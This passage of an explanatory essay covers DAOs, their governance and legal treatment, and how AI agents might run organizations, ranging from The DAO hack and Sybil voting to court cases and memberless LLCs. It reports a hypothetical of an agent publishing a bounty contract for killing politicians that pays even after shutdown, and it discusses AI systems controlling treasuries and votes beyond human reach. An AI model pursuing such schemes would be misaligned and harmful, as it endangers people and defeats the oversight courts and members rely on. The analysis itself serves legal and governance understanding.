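An AI-run organization would struggle to use the same defense. The ruling interprets one statute, which Congress can amend, and it covers only code that nobody can change. The law firm BCLP's note *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* points out that many DAOs keep some control over their networks, so the reasoning would seem not to apply to them. An organization that wants to fix bugs, change suppliers or raise its prices also needs that control. It could put a narrow function such as escrow into unchangeable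 code, but hardly its whole business.

### Suppliers who don't know their customer

Marino and Juels argue that guaranteed payment would make it easier for AI agents to attract two groups of suppliers. One is criminals, who tend not to trust each other and can't sue when a deal goes wrong. In the paper's example, an agent bets on politicians' deaths and then publishes a smart contract that offers a bounty for killing them. The contract could still pay even if someone shut the agent down. The other is honest businesses, such as sellers of computing power, that don't know they are dealing with an AI. They might not ask, because the customer's identity matters less to them once the money is locked.

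The logic is sound for payment, but the paper supports it with a hypothetical scenario, not evidence that suppliers behave this way. Marino and Juels add that payment is automatic only if the contract can establish that its conditions have been met, which again raises the oracle problem. News reports could establish that a politician had died, but not so easily that the person claiming the bounty was responsible.

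Marino and Juels also record several opposing views and call many of them reasonable. Some smart contracts contain "escape hatches" that let someone intervene, stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and Ethereum's users have rolled back its history at least once. Any of these would weaken the guarantee. Critics might also say that AI agents would only be committing familiar blockchain crimes. Marino and Juels answer that AI agents can operate on a far larger scale than people and may pursue harmful goals that nobody gave them.

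An honest seller of computing power may not need a smart contract. It can charge by the hour in advance and switch off the machines when the payments stop, so it never has to trust the customer with more than an hour's bill.

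## How a decentralized autonomous organization decides, and who controls it

A business can hardly run on code that nobody can change, so a DAO adds a procedure for making decisions, usually a vote in which each token counts once. Whoever can win or overrule these votes therefore controls the money in the DAO's smart contracts.

### Companies without managers

The original idea was to automate management and had little to do with voting. According to the glossary entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization*, early cryptocurrency enthusiasts discussed "decentralized autonomous corporations" in forums and chats, and the term spread in 2013 through essays by Daniel Larimer, Vitalik Buterin and others. Buterin, who later co-founded Ethereum, observed that two centuries of automation had replaced manual workers but not managers, and in *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation* (2013)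 he asked whether management could be automated instead. Code would replace the mission statement and the board, earn revenue, pay people for specific jobs and find its own hardware.

Buterin proposed running the company on many machines so that no single hardware owner could switch it off or take its money. For example, a thousand computers might each hold a piece of the company's private key, and any 501 of them, but no fewer, could together sign a payment. He expected to use outside contractors, who in 2013 would have been people, for "more complex high-level thinking tasks."

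A few months later, Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, complained that nobody knew what these terms meant and tried to sort them out. In a decentralized organization (DO), humans make the decisions through a procedure written in code. A DAO in some way makes decisions for itself and hires humans for the jobs it can't do, an arrangement he summarized as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". He admitted that the line was hard to draw and offered a test based on how we should view a majority of members getting together to steer the organization. That is how a DO is supposed to work, but in a DAO it is a bug.

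By Buterin's test, nearly everything now called a DAO is a DO, because whoever holds a majority of the tokens is meant to decide. *Mapping the Future of Legal Personality* (Ganado, Ellul and colleagues, 2020) traces the looser usage to The DAO, a 2016 crowdfunding project whose "autonomy" consisted of automated dealings between its participants. Since then, "autonomous" has meant either that the rules execute automatically or that no human makes the decisions. Most DAOs are autonomous only in the first sense, so anyone who assumes the second will badly overestimate how many organizations already run without humans.

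### The DAO of 2016

The DAO was meant to be an investment fund without fund managers. In the spring of 2016, people bought its tokens with ether, and token holders were to vote on which projects to finance. It raised about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time.

Holders who disagreed with the majority could "split", which moved their share of the ether into a new child DAO. On 17 June an attacker found a flaw in this function. Buterin (2016) described it that day, in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, as a recursive call. Suppose a holder's share is 100 ether. A safe program would cancel the holder's tokens and then move the 100 ether. The DAO's program moved the ether first, then briefly handed control to a program chosen by the holder before canceling the tokens. The attacker's program requested the split again before the tokens were canceled, so another 100 ether moved. Ten rounds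 within one transaction would move 1,000 ether on a claim to 100.

The code had run as written, but not as its programmers intended. Another of its rules prevented anyone from withdrawing ether from a new child DAO for about 27 days, which gave Ethereum's users time to respond. The first proposal was a software update that would freeze the ether where it was. A later proposal, set out in *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), was more drastic. At block 1,920,000, updated software would move all the ether in The DAO and its children to a new contract, where anyone could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. Wilcke wrote that the Ethereum Foundation could not make the decision itself. A poll of ether holders would determine whether Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, followed the plan by default.

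The transfer happened on 20 July. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that about 85% of miners, who at the time added blocks to the ledger, had adopted the change, and that investors had already received some 4.5 million ether. The remaining miners kept the old rules on a blockchain that became known as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's gains were not reversed. Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, told users that anyone who had owned ether before the split now had coins on both Ethereum and Ethereum Classic.

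The attack is still in the ledger, so it isn't quite right to describe this as rewriting history, as people often do. The balances changed because most of the network agreed to run software that made one exception to its own rules. A DAO's rules therefore stay fixed only while the people who run the underlying blockchain tolerate the results. These people need not hold the DAO's keys or tokens, and they could in principle intervene in the same way against an AI-run organization that alarmed them enough.

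I wouldn't

 count on it happening often, though. The rescue needed a huge sum, an attacker who couldn't withdraw for weeks, and a willingness to split the network in two. A DAO that loses $1 million today can expect no such help.

### How a DAO spends money today

After the attack, Buterin advised against putting more than about $10 million into one contract until programmers had more experience. By March 2025, the treasury of the DAO that governs Arbitrum was worth over $1.3 billion, according to Entropy Advisors' *Arbitrum DAO* (2025). Arbitrum is a network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and relies on Ethereum for security.

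In a simplified example, a DAO has issued 1,000,000 governance tokens, which carry votes, and has $5 million in stablecoins in its treasury. Alice, a member, wants the DAO to pay Bob $50,000 to check its code.

1. Alice posts the idea on the DAO's forum. Members then take a poll on Snapshot, a site where they sign votes with their wallets and pay no blockchain fees. The poll moves no money.
2. Alice submits a formal proposal to the DAO's governor contract, including the exact instruction to send 50,000 stablecoins to Bob's address. To discourage spam, the contract accepts proposals only from members with at least 10,000 votes.
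3. The contract counts votes by the tokens each address held at a particular block. Nobody can vote, pass the tokens to a friend and have the friend vote with them again.
4. Voting stays open for a week. Members with 35,000 tokens vote for the payment and members with 25,000 vote against. The total of 60,000 exceeds the required minimum, or quorum, of 40,000, so the proposal passes.
5. Nothing happens for two days. Members can use the delay to inspect the instruction again, or to sell their tokens if they dislike the result.
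6. Somebody sends a transaction telling the contract to carry out the proposal, and Bob gets the money. No treasurer has to approve it.

Thresholds and delays vary, but the mechanism is standard. At Uniswap, a token exchange, a contract named Governor Bravo handles each proposal from creation to execution, according to *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025).

Members who don't want to study every proposal can keep their tokens and assign their votes to a delegate, the closest equivalent most DAOs have to a politician.

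People may also control how money is paid out after a vote. In 2026 the DAO behind ENS, a service that gives blockchain addresses readable names, approved a program to reward delegation. The follow-up proposal by avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.48] [Executable] Delegation Incentives Program (Funding Transfer)*, automatically moved 90,000 ENS tokens and 5 ether from the treasury to a shared-signature wallet. A committee of stewards would then distribute the money over three months.

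Some committees may also be able to cancel a proposal during the delay or replace faulty contracts in an emergency, and a project's developers sometimes keep an administrator key that gives them the same powers. There are good reasons to have these powers, since flaws in code can be exploited, as happened in 2016 when an attacker drained ether from The DAO. But someone who can replace the governor contract can control the organization without winning any votes.

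### How few people decide

Most token holders don't vote, and a few of those who do have most of the votes. In 17 of 21 governance systems studied by Feichtinger and colleagues, fewer than 10 participants had control, according to *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025). *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* reports that Uniswap's largest voter cast an average of 46% of the votes between September 2020 and April 2022, though concentration gradually declined. In a case study of Uniswap and the lending service Compound, Messias found that it took an average of only 2.84 voters to reach half the votes on a proposal.

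These are mostly large, early DAOs, and some of the data is several years old. Newer work doesn't suggest the problem has gone away. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reviews a comparison of DAOs that give votes for tokens, for shares or for reputation. Token voting was the most concentrated, and participation was low under all three systems. Samples can also understate how concentrated control is. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) examines 48 DAOs as they stood on 1 September 2025, but leaves out those where a small closed group makes all the decisions.

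*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes an analysis of 872 DAOs in which insiders (developers, administrators and other contributors) had enough votes to decide alone in 7.54%, or about 66 of them. In the rest, insiders needed support from other voters, although that support may have come from one big investor.

*QOC DAO* (2025) cites turnout of 20–30% of token holders on critical votes as an example of low engagement. Turnout looks even lower at Arbitrum, where Entropy Advisors counted about 240,000 delegates in March 2025. Event Horizon, a group that tries to increase participation, put the number of actual voters at a little over 3,000. Only about 280 of them voted with at least 1,000 ARB, Arbitrum's token, then worth around $500. Not voting is understandable, since reading proposals takes hours and $500 worth of votes almost never changes a result.

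*Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) argues that delegation, which ought to reduce inequality, often makes it worse in practice. Tally, a popular voting site, lets users sort delegates by existing voting power but offers little help in finding one who shares their views.

Low turnout makes a DAO cheap to control. In Alice's DAO, only 60,000 of the million tokens usually vote. A newcomer could buy 60,001 tokens from holders who never vote and then win even if every regular voter objected. At $5 a token, that would cost about $300,000, and the treasury contains $5 million. The attack is far from certain to work, because other holders who don't usually vote might oppose it in time, or a committee might cancel the proposal. An AI system with a wallet could buy the tokens as easily as a person could.

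### One holder who looks like a crowd

All these studies count addresses or accounts, and one person can have as many addresses as they like. If 200 addresses vote in Alice's DAO with 300 tokens each, voting power looks equal, because each address has 0.5% of the votes and a majority takes 101 addresses. But if one controller has the keys to 120 of them, that controller has 36,000 of the 60,000 votes and decides every outcome.

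Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. How much the attacker gains depends on how the DAO counts votes. Some DAOs limit the influence of large holders through quadratic voting, in which an address's votes equal the square root of its token count. An address with 300 tokens gets about 17 votes.

| Voting rule | Controller's share with one address | Controller's share with 120 addresses |
|---|---|---|
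| One vote per token | 60% | 60% |
| One vote per address | 1.2% | 60% |
| Quadratic voting | 12% | 60% |

Splitting tokens across wallets hides who holds them but adds no votes under ordinary token voting. Under the two fairer-looking rules, it gives the holder the majority. For either of those rules to work, a DAO has to check that its members are different people, so they give up some of the anonymity that attracted them.

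Counting addresses can also understate the number of holders, since an exchange may keep thousands of customers' tokens at one address. Analysts can sometimes tell from transaction patterns that the same party controls several addresses. Members usually rely on cruder signs, such as whether the other voters seem like different people on the forum. Language models make that a poor test, because one program can easily write in 120 different voices.

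### What AI systems have done in DAOs

AI systems already do a fair amount of the work around a vote. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes agents that draft proposals and submit them to the blockchain, and tools that flag a proposal whose code doesn't match its description. It also says that SingularityDAO and ElizaOS use agents to trade automatically when managing portfolios.

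Agents that take part in governing are much rarer. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to 1 September 2026, classified 855 blockchain projects involving AI. Of these, 91 mentioned governance, voting or DAOs, and 44 did so in a sentence that also mentioned an agent. Most of the 44 were selling tokens that gave people ordinary voting rights, or describing rules for controlling agents. Only 10 described agents as participants in governance, including a voting delegate named Governatooorr, a venture fund led by an agent, and a project with an agent as "CEO". One of the 10 was a large general-purpose blockchain, and the other nine had a combined market value of $50 million, out of $15.46 billion for all 855. Even these counts rely on the projects' own descriptions, which tend to be exaggerated.

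Voting sensibly doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In *DAO-AI* (2025), the simulated votes of an agent with no actual voting power matched the real outcome about 93% of the time. That figure is less impressive if most proposals pass, since a program that always voted yes would also do well.

In September 2024 the Arbitrum DAO lent a group called Event Horizon the votes of 7 million ARB from its treasury for one year. The tokens were worth about $3.5 million at the price given above. The plan was to let small holders vote through a shared pool, which would give each of them far more influence than their own tokens could. For six months only 10 to 15 people voted on a typical proposal. Event Horizon then offered each user an AI agent that would learn their preferences from a few questions, which took under two minutes to answer, and then vote for them. Within two weeks the pool had about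 150 voters.

It was unclear whether the pool had 150 people. Event Horizon disclosed a recent Sybil incident, which it blamed on a weak identity check, and acknowledged that it could not be certain each agent represented a different person. It responded by blocking VPNs and limiting how many agents could come from one location. The pool cast its votes as a block, so if a simple majority of 187 agents decided, someone with 94 of them would direct 7 million votes without owning any tokens. But a separate committee held the tokens and could veto the pool's votes, and Event Horizon offered to abstain whenever it might decide a close vote.

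In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research group active in Arbitrum's governance, pointed out that the DAO had never approved the switch to AI. By then the pool was the 19th largest delegate. L2BEAT proposed three options: leave the delegation alone, cut it to 100,000 ARB, or end it. In the forum thread *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, many delegates liked the experiment but thought it had too many votes for something nobody had authorized. One delegate group, SEEDGov, noted that there were now 187 active agents, but only 18 individuals had voted in December, and wondered who controlled the agents. The vote within the pool was 189 to 25 for the cut to 100,000, with a few votes for other choices. The DAO chose that option, and the committee sent 6.9 million ARB back to the treasury.

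In the best-documented case of AI delegates with substantial voting power, humans eventually took most of that power away with little conflict. They could do so because the DAO had always owned the 7 million ARB delegated to the agents. It could not have recalled the tokens if the agents had owned them.

### An AI-run DAO from the inside and the outside

An AI system could run a DAO without casting a vote. Buterin remarked in 2014 that there is no real difference between making decisions and controlling all the information behind them. If one system drafts the proposals, summarizes them for busy members and recommends how to vote, the DAO will mostly adopt that system's operating decisions, because the members seldom use the formal powers they keep.

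Such a DAO might be pleasant to belong to. Proposals would arrive on time with clear reasons, somebody would answer questions on the forum, and payments would go out after each vote. Event Horizon's users could preview their agent's vote and step in, and members of other DAOs might have the same right. A member would have more cause for suspicion if she voted against the majority for a year and never affected the result, although this is also normal for small token holders in a DAO that a few rich humans control.

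An outsider can see the treasury, the text of each proposal and every vote cast on the blockchain, which is far more than most companies publish about their boards. But these records don't show whether a person or a program signed a transaction. *Toward Web 4.0* proposes capping the share of voting power that AI agents may hold, and notes that no current DAO has such a cap. Enforcing one would be difficult, because an agent could get around it by voting from an address that nobody had labeled as AI.

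The contracts themselves are a better place to look. Anyone who can read the code can usually find out whether some address can cancel votes or replace the rules, and how many signatures that requires, but identifying the signers takes other evidence.

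## How the law treats organizations that never registered

The legal position of the people behind a DAO depends on facts outside the blockchain, especially whether they were running a business together. Many DAOs never formed a company, and some of their founders seem to have hoped this would leave creditors and regulators with nobody to sue. So far, American courts have mostly ruled that someone can still be sued.

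### Partners by default

People who carry on a business together for profit can become partners without filing or signing anything. California's statute, which Chhabria (2024) applied in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, covers two or more persons who run a business for profit as co-owners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Most other American states use nearly the same words, and Britain's Partnership Act 1890 has a similar rule.

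People who run a business together without registering it can each be liable for all of its unpaid debts. Suppose Alice and Bob run a website that lends cryptocurrency, never form a company, and agree that Alice gets 5% of the profits. A mistake in their code costs a customer $100,000, and the business has only $10,000. The customer usually has to collect from the business first, but can then collect the other $90,000 from Alice alone. If Alice can find Bob, she can ask him to pay his share afterwards.

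A DAO may have thousands of members, most of them known only by a wallet address, so a creditor will look for those who can be identified and have money.

### bZx and Ooki

bZx was a set of smart contracts for borrowing cryptocurrency and trading with it. A company, bZeroX LLC, ran it until its founders handed control to a DAO. After a phishing attack on one of the developers, users who had lost $1.7 million sued the DAO and several people and firms connected with it, alleging negligence.

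In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California let the partnership claim go ahead. As lawyers at Perkins Coie explain in Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* (2025), the defendants contested only one part of the legal test, whether token holders were co-owners. They did not dispute that there was an association of two or more persons running a business for profit. The court found co-ownership plausible because the tokens carried votes and might carry a share of the profits. On that reasoning, someone who bought a few tokens and never voted could also be a partner. The court had little sympathy for the complaint that this was harsh, because the founders had passed over legal forms that limit liability and had described the change to a DAO as a way to "future-proof" the protocol.

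The *Sarcuni* ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a claim. The court therefore did not find that anyone actually was a partner.

The DAO later took the name Ooki. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and similar trading, sued it for offering such trading to the public without registering or checking who its customers were. The CFTC called Ooki an unincorporated association, a group of people who join by consent for a common purpose and need not seek profit. The complaint treated token holders as members if they had voted.

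Ooki had no office where the CFTC could deliver the court papers. Matsumura and Hopkins report in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs* that the court accepted a post on the DAO's discussion forum instead. Several outside groups filed briefs arguing that the DAO was only technology. The judge disagreed, finding that the token holders were persons, that at least the two founders had joined by mutual consent, and that governing the treasury was a common purpose.

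Nobody appeared in court for Ooki, and in June 2023 the CFTC won by default. The court imposed a penalty of over $630,000, permanently banned the unlawful trading, and ordered the removal of the DAO's website. In a default judgment, the court accepts the complaint's factual allegations as true because nobody has contested them. Matsumura and Hopkins point out that members of a DAO have little reason to contest them, since anyone who appears in its defense reveals their identity to the plaintiff.

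### Lido, and why one investor got out

Lido is a much bigger business than bZx. It pools its users' ether and stakes it with the validators who keep Ethereum running. It gives users 90% of the rewards, gives the validators 5% and keeps 5%. According to the complaint against it, Lido had staked more than $30 billion worth of ether, which would bring it around $50 million a year, and had hired more than 70 people. The founders created a billion governance tokens, called LDO, put 36% of them in the treasury, and distributed the rest among themselves and early investors.

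Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO on an exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued on behalf of everyone in his position, arguing that LDO was a security that Lido should have registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The founders were hard to reach. One lived in Cyprus and another on a remote Australian island territory, and nobody seemed to know where the third was, so Samuels also sued four investment firms as Lido's partners.

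Lido itself did not answer. The court treated it as served from 27 June 2024, and the papers were posted on Lido's own forum as a *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint*. Dolphin CL, LLC then argued in court that Lido was just software. It said that anyone could copy the code, that the token votes were only "polls", and that Lido could not have employees because it was not a legal entity. Judge Chhabria found some of this circular. The complaint described "an entity run by people", and Samuels was suing whoever operated one particular deployment of the code, not the code itself.

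The investors had a better argument, that under California law a new partner needs the consent of all the others, whereas anyone can buy LDO. Chhabria replied that this is only a default, which partners can change by an unwritten or even an implied agreement. Founders who issue a tradable voting token have presumably agreed to let strangers in. Some defendants also objected that nobody had agreed to share profits and losses, but California treats profit sharing as evidence of a partnership, not a requirement.

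That left the question of which investors had joined. Chhabria looked at what each had done besides buying tokens:

- Paradigm had bought 100 million LDO, a tenth of the total. It had reportedly guided Lido's development, and it contributed research and code.
- Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million, had announced that it would contribute as a "governance participant", and had given an opinion on what Lido should focus on.
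- Dragonfly had spent $25 million and had then used its votes to approve a sale of more tokens to itself, saying that it looked forward to being more active. Chhabria considered this a closer call.
- Robot Ventures had taken part in a purchase of 30 million LDO alongside other buyers. One of its founders had praised Lido, and Lido had called it a strategic partner.

The court dismissed the claims against Robot Ventures only. The complaint did not allege that the firm had taken part in governance or had said that it would, and buying an unknown number of tokens was not enough to make it a partner. Samuels can try to add it back if evidence turns up that it was more active. Distinguishing active holders from passive ones is reasonable as partnership law, but it gives large holders an incentive to stay out of governance, and DAOs already have too few voters.

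The partnership theory is also hard to apply to smaller token holders. Samuels argued that only holders with enough tokens to participate meaningfully were partners, a narrower theory than the one in *Sarcuni*. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that every LDO token comes with a vote, so it is unclear where meaningful participation starts. The post also warns that someone who buys tokens secondhand could take on almost limitless old debts. Chhabria's ruling partly answers that worry by noting that a partner may not be liable for what happened before they joined. They would still be exposed to liability for what the DAO did afterward.

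### What courts have decided since

The Lido case has since moved slowly. On 3 September 2025 the court ruled that defendants had waived any right to take the dispute to private arbitration, because they had litigated for so many months before asking for it (Donoho, *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*, 2025). In October the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided much the same about investors in the lending service Compound in *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC* (2025). It added that the investors could not have relied on an arbitration agreement they had never signed (Mealey's, *9th Circuit*, 2025). The Compound decision is not a precedent, and both rulings address only whether the disputes go to court or arbitration, leaving open whether a DAO is a partnership.

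Matsumura and Hopkins conclude that DAOs "have the legal capacity to be sued", but that is a stronger claim than the rulings support. As of September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government, only federal courts in California had considered the question, and none had answered it after hearing the evidence. A DAO with a treasury, staff and votes will probably count as something a plaintiff can sue.

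Creditors have already acted without waiting for a legal answer. On 18 April 2026 thieves exploited Kelp DAO's bridge, software that moves tokens between blockchains, and sent 30,766 of the stolen ether to the Arbitrum network. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* describes how Arbitrum's Security Council, a committee with emergency powers, upgraded one of the network's core contracts three days later. The upgrade froze the ether, worth about $71 million.

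Then a lawyer, Charles Gerstein, claimed it for clients who held court judgments against North Korea, including one from 2015 in favor of Han Kim and Yong Kim. On 1 May he posted on Arbitrum's forum a restraining notice, which forbids the holder of an asset from transferring it, and three writs of execution, which creditors use to seize property. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, addressed all of them simply to "Arbitrum DAO", and a federal court in New York had authorized him to deliver them this way. ForkLog reports that the papers classify the DAO as a general partnership, which appears to be the creditors' own label rather than a court ruling.

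Arbitrum's members wanted to send the ether to Aave LLC, a company connected with a large lending service, as part of a rescue for Kelp's users. On 8 May Judge Margaret Garnett changed the notice so the DAO could vote on the transfer and make it without breaching the order. yyctrader explains in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* that the freeze would still apply to the money after it moved to Aave LLC.

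So a judge can regulate a vote by an organization whose legal status is unsettled. It helped that a committee could control the contract and that the money was going to a registered company with a lot to lose by ignoring a court.

### If software holds every token

If AI agents hold all of a DAO's governance tokens and all the keys to its treasury, whether the DAO is a partnership depends on who, if anyone, is behind the agents.

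If Alice runs all the agents, there is no partnership, because a partnership needs at least two partners. She is in business on her own account and owes all the debts. If Alice runs half the agents and Bob the other half, and they set up the organization to make money for both of them, they are probably partners even if neither has ever voted. Companies can be partners too, as Chhabria noted, so putting a company behind each agent would not prevent a partnership, though creditors could then usually reach only the companies' assets.

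The hard case is a DAO with no human members, perhaps because its founders have died or thrown away their keys. On ordinary principles it is not a partnership, because it has no partners, and it is not an unincorporated association, because every definition requires two or more persons who have joined by consent. The members of an association need not all be identifiable, though, and from outside, a DAO with no human members looks just like one whose members are hiding. A judge who reads that the DAO has been paying contractors and winning customers will probably suspect that it has hidden members, at least at the early stage these cases have reached. The plaintiff would eventually have to prove that those people exist.

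Enforcement would go wrong in several places:

- A court could authorize service by forum post, and an agent might well read the post. It might even try to hire a lawyer. The lawyer would then need a client with the legal capacity to give instructions.
- A fine is only a debt until someone collects it. If software alone holds the keys, there is no treasurer to threaten with contempt of court.
- Nobody can dissolve a legal entity that never existed. A judge could order the software to stop, but the order would need a human or company with the power to stop it.

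Courts would therefore look for people connected to the organization, starting with its founders. When Dolphin argued that no one had been shown to have deployed Lido, Chhabria answered that the plaintiff had alleged in the complaint that the founders did. A partner who leaves generally remains liable for earlier debts, and sometimes for later ones if the other side had no notice of the departure. Courts would next look to the stablecoin issuer, the website's host and any exchange the money passes through. Orders aimed at assets can be very large. After a hack on 29 October, the exchange Binance said it had secured a worldwide freezing order from courts in Abu Dhabi, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*.

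If a DAO with no persons in it can't be sued, it very likely can't sue either, so a contractor who took its money and did no work could keep the money. The DAO also would not legally own its treasury.

### Legal wrappers

A legal wrapper gives a DAO a recognized form that can own property and go to court. PleasrDAO, a group that collects art, used its wrapper to enforce its rights in a dispute over a music album, which a bare set of smart contracts could hardly have done. It had paid more than $4.7 million for the only copy of the album, but the former owner, Martin Shkreli, had kept copies of the music and played parts of it online. PleasrDAO sued as a Cayman Islands foundation company and got an injunction that made Shkreli hand over his copies.

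Most legal wrappers for DAOs start with a filing. In 2021, Wyoming created a DAO version of the limited liability company. The founders file articles declaring that the company is a DAO, and its name must also show this. They must give the state a public identifier, such as an address, for the smart contracts that run the company. The company needs a registered agent in Wyoming, but its token holders' names do not go on the public record. The identifier is an unusual disclosure, and it is useful to investigators because it links a registered name to the DAO's payments.

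The 2021 act also let a DAO declare itself "algorithmically managed", meaning managed by smart contracts instead of members, but only if the contracts could be updated. Amendments in 2022 seem to have narrowed this further, to management by the members or by the members together with smart contracts. The updating rule makes it hard for a DAO to have both Wyoming's protection and the defense from *Van Loon*, where Tornado Cash's contracts escaped sanctions because nobody could change them.

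Utah's act, in force since 2024, gives DAOs a limited-liability form of their own. A DAO must file a certificate with the state and appoint an agent to receive legal papers, but its members can remain anonymous to the public. The Marshall Islands, which has long registered foreign companies and ships, has had a DAO law since 2022. It resembles Wyoming's, except that holders of a large share of the votes must identify themselves to the authorities.

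A foundation, by contrast, is a separate body that acts for the DAO. A Cayman foundation company can exist without shareholders or members, and its rules can require its directors to carry out the token holders' decisions. The foundation signs leases, hires staff and holds trademarks. The Arbitrum and ENS DAOs both use one. The registry lists the foundation and its directors, but not the token holders who instruct them.

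Such a body protects people only for what actually goes through it, so it can't shield those who run a business it disclaims. Lido's founders had also set up legal entities, and the defendants argued that this showed Lido was not a partnership. Chhabria was not persuaded. According to the complaint, those entities ran a website, and their own documents repeatedly denied that they controlled the DAO. Matsumura and Hopkins suggest that investors can protect themselves by holding their tokens through a limited-liability company or buying insurance. Their own firm sells this kind of insurance, so it has a financial interest in the second suggestion.

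### Legal personality without a filing

Two other wrappers require no filing. Wyoming's Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, which took effect in July 2024, created the DUNA. To form one, at least 100 members must agree to join for a common nonprofit purpose, under rules that can be written as code. The association then has legal personality, and its members do not owe its debts merely because they are members. It may file a statement naming an agent to receive legal papers, but it does not have to file one to exist.

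Although a DUNA is a nonprofit, it can run a business and earn a profit as long as the money goes to its common purpose. It can pay members reasonable amounts for work, including work on governance, but it can't pay them dividends. The ban on dividends removes one of the facts that counted against Lido, whose fees might one day have gone to token holders.

Switzerland has had something similar for over a century. Under article 60 of its Civil Code, an association with a noncommercial purpose becomes a legal person as soon as its written articles show that it intends to be one. Its debts are normally payable from its own assets, not by its members. Some associations must enter the commercial register, but they are legal persons even before they do. This duty applies to an association that carries on a commercial operation, is large enough to need an audit, or, since 2023, mainly collects or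 distributes money abroad for charitable and similar purposes.

An organization can have legal personality without being registered. A default partnership in California, for example, is an entity distinct from its partners, so if Lido is a partnership there, it could own property in its own name without ever having filed a form. Its partners, however, would not be protected from its debts. English law, by contrast, does not treat an ordinary partnership as a legal person.

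| Form | Filing needed to exist | Legal personality | Members liable for its debts | What the public record must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General partnership (California) | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Wyoming DAO LLC | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Name, agent, identifier of its smart contracts |
| Utah DAO | Yes | Yes | Usually not | Certificate and agent |
| Marshall Islands DAO LLC | Yes | Yes | Usually not | The company, but not its token holders |
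| Cayman foundation company | Yes | Yes | Need not have any members | The foundation and its directors |
| Wyoming DUNA | No | Yes | Usually not | Nothing |
| Swiss noncommercial association | No | Yes | Usually not | Nothing, unless it has a duty to register |

AI agents probably could not form a DUNA among themselves, because its members have to be legal persons. But no official counts the members when a DUNA begins. If Alice controls 120 addresses and calls them 120 members, the association looks valid on the blockchain, and there is no certificate for an official to refuse. The flaw would surface only when somebody sued and a court asked who the members were. The court could then find that the association had never existed and that its debts had always been Alice's. A DUNA's founder lacks the registrar's approval that would give some assurance on this point.

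### Who uses wrappers, and what happens when one dissolves

Adoption is easier to show with examples than with totals, partly because no official list of DUNAs can be complete. American CryptoFed DAO became Wyoming's first DAO company in 2021. CityDAO used its own Wyoming company to buy 40 acres of land in the state, which a wallet can't do. The best-known DUNA belongs to Uniswap, whose token holders voted in 2025 to adopt the form under the name DUNI. Nouns, a DAO that funds projects from the sale of digital artworks, has also adopted it. These are mostly organizations with large treasuries and lawyers, so they are weak evidence of what small DAOs do, especially those that would prefer not to be noticed.

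Some lawyers and programmers doubt that wrappers give the state much control over DAOs. If a court or a registrar dissolves an ordinary company, its bank stops taking its instructions and its contracts have to be wound up. A smart contract can make payments whether or not a wrapper still exists. In November 2023 the Aragon Association, a Swiss association that looked after software for building DAOs, announced that it would dissolve and let holders of its token exchange them for most of its treasury. DAOs built with the software could carry on. The Ooki judgment had a similar limit, because removing a website does not remove contracts from Ethereum, and anyone who knows how can still use them directly.

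The argument is right about the code but leaves out the people. Those in charge of a winding-up are supposed to pay creditors before anyone else, and in Wyoming the smart contracts are supposed to be ones that somebody can change. If the members ignore these rules and keep running the business for profit after their company no longer exists, they lose the limited liability it gave them. In California, at least, they are then a partnership, because they are two or more persons carrying on a business as co-owners.

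## Registered companies controlled by software

A DAO's members can limit their liability by adopting a legal wrapper. Software could get much the same benefit if someone registered an ordinary company and arranged for it to follow the software's decisions. The registry entry would look like any other, and the company could open bank accounts, sign leases and go to court in its own name. Bayern, who had already described software that controls bitcoin, worked out how to do this with an American LLC.

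### An LLC that follows an algorithm

An LLC's internal rules are in its operating agreement, a private contract that its founders can write almost as they like. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) describes four steps that use this freedom, each with its own legal premise. Suppose Alice wants her file-storage program to have a company.

1. Alice forms an LLC with herself as the only member, or owner. Nobody now disputes that an LLC can have a single member.
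2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever the program determines. The premise is that a contract can defer to any system whose output people can verify. For example, the agreement might bind the LLC to every order that the program signs with a certain private key.
3. She transfers the servers and her rights in the code to the LLC, which can own property like any other company.
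4. She withdraws, on the premise that an LLC can carry on with no members at all.

The LLC, not the program, is the legal person, and the program's decisions count as the LLC's. If the program orders $5,000 of disk space, the LLC owes the supplier that amount, and the supplier can sue the LLC for it. Bayern suggests avoiding default judgments by programming the software to hire a lawyer, or by keeping one on retainer with power only to defend the company.

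If Alice skipped the last step and stayed on as sole member, she could rewrite the operating agreement whenever she liked and take the profits, so the program would run the company only as long as she let it.

Another legal scholar, Lauren Scholz, has suggested that an open-ended agreement to defer to software may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that founders can make the agreement as definite as they need. Most of the dispute is about whether Alice can leave.

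### Members without power

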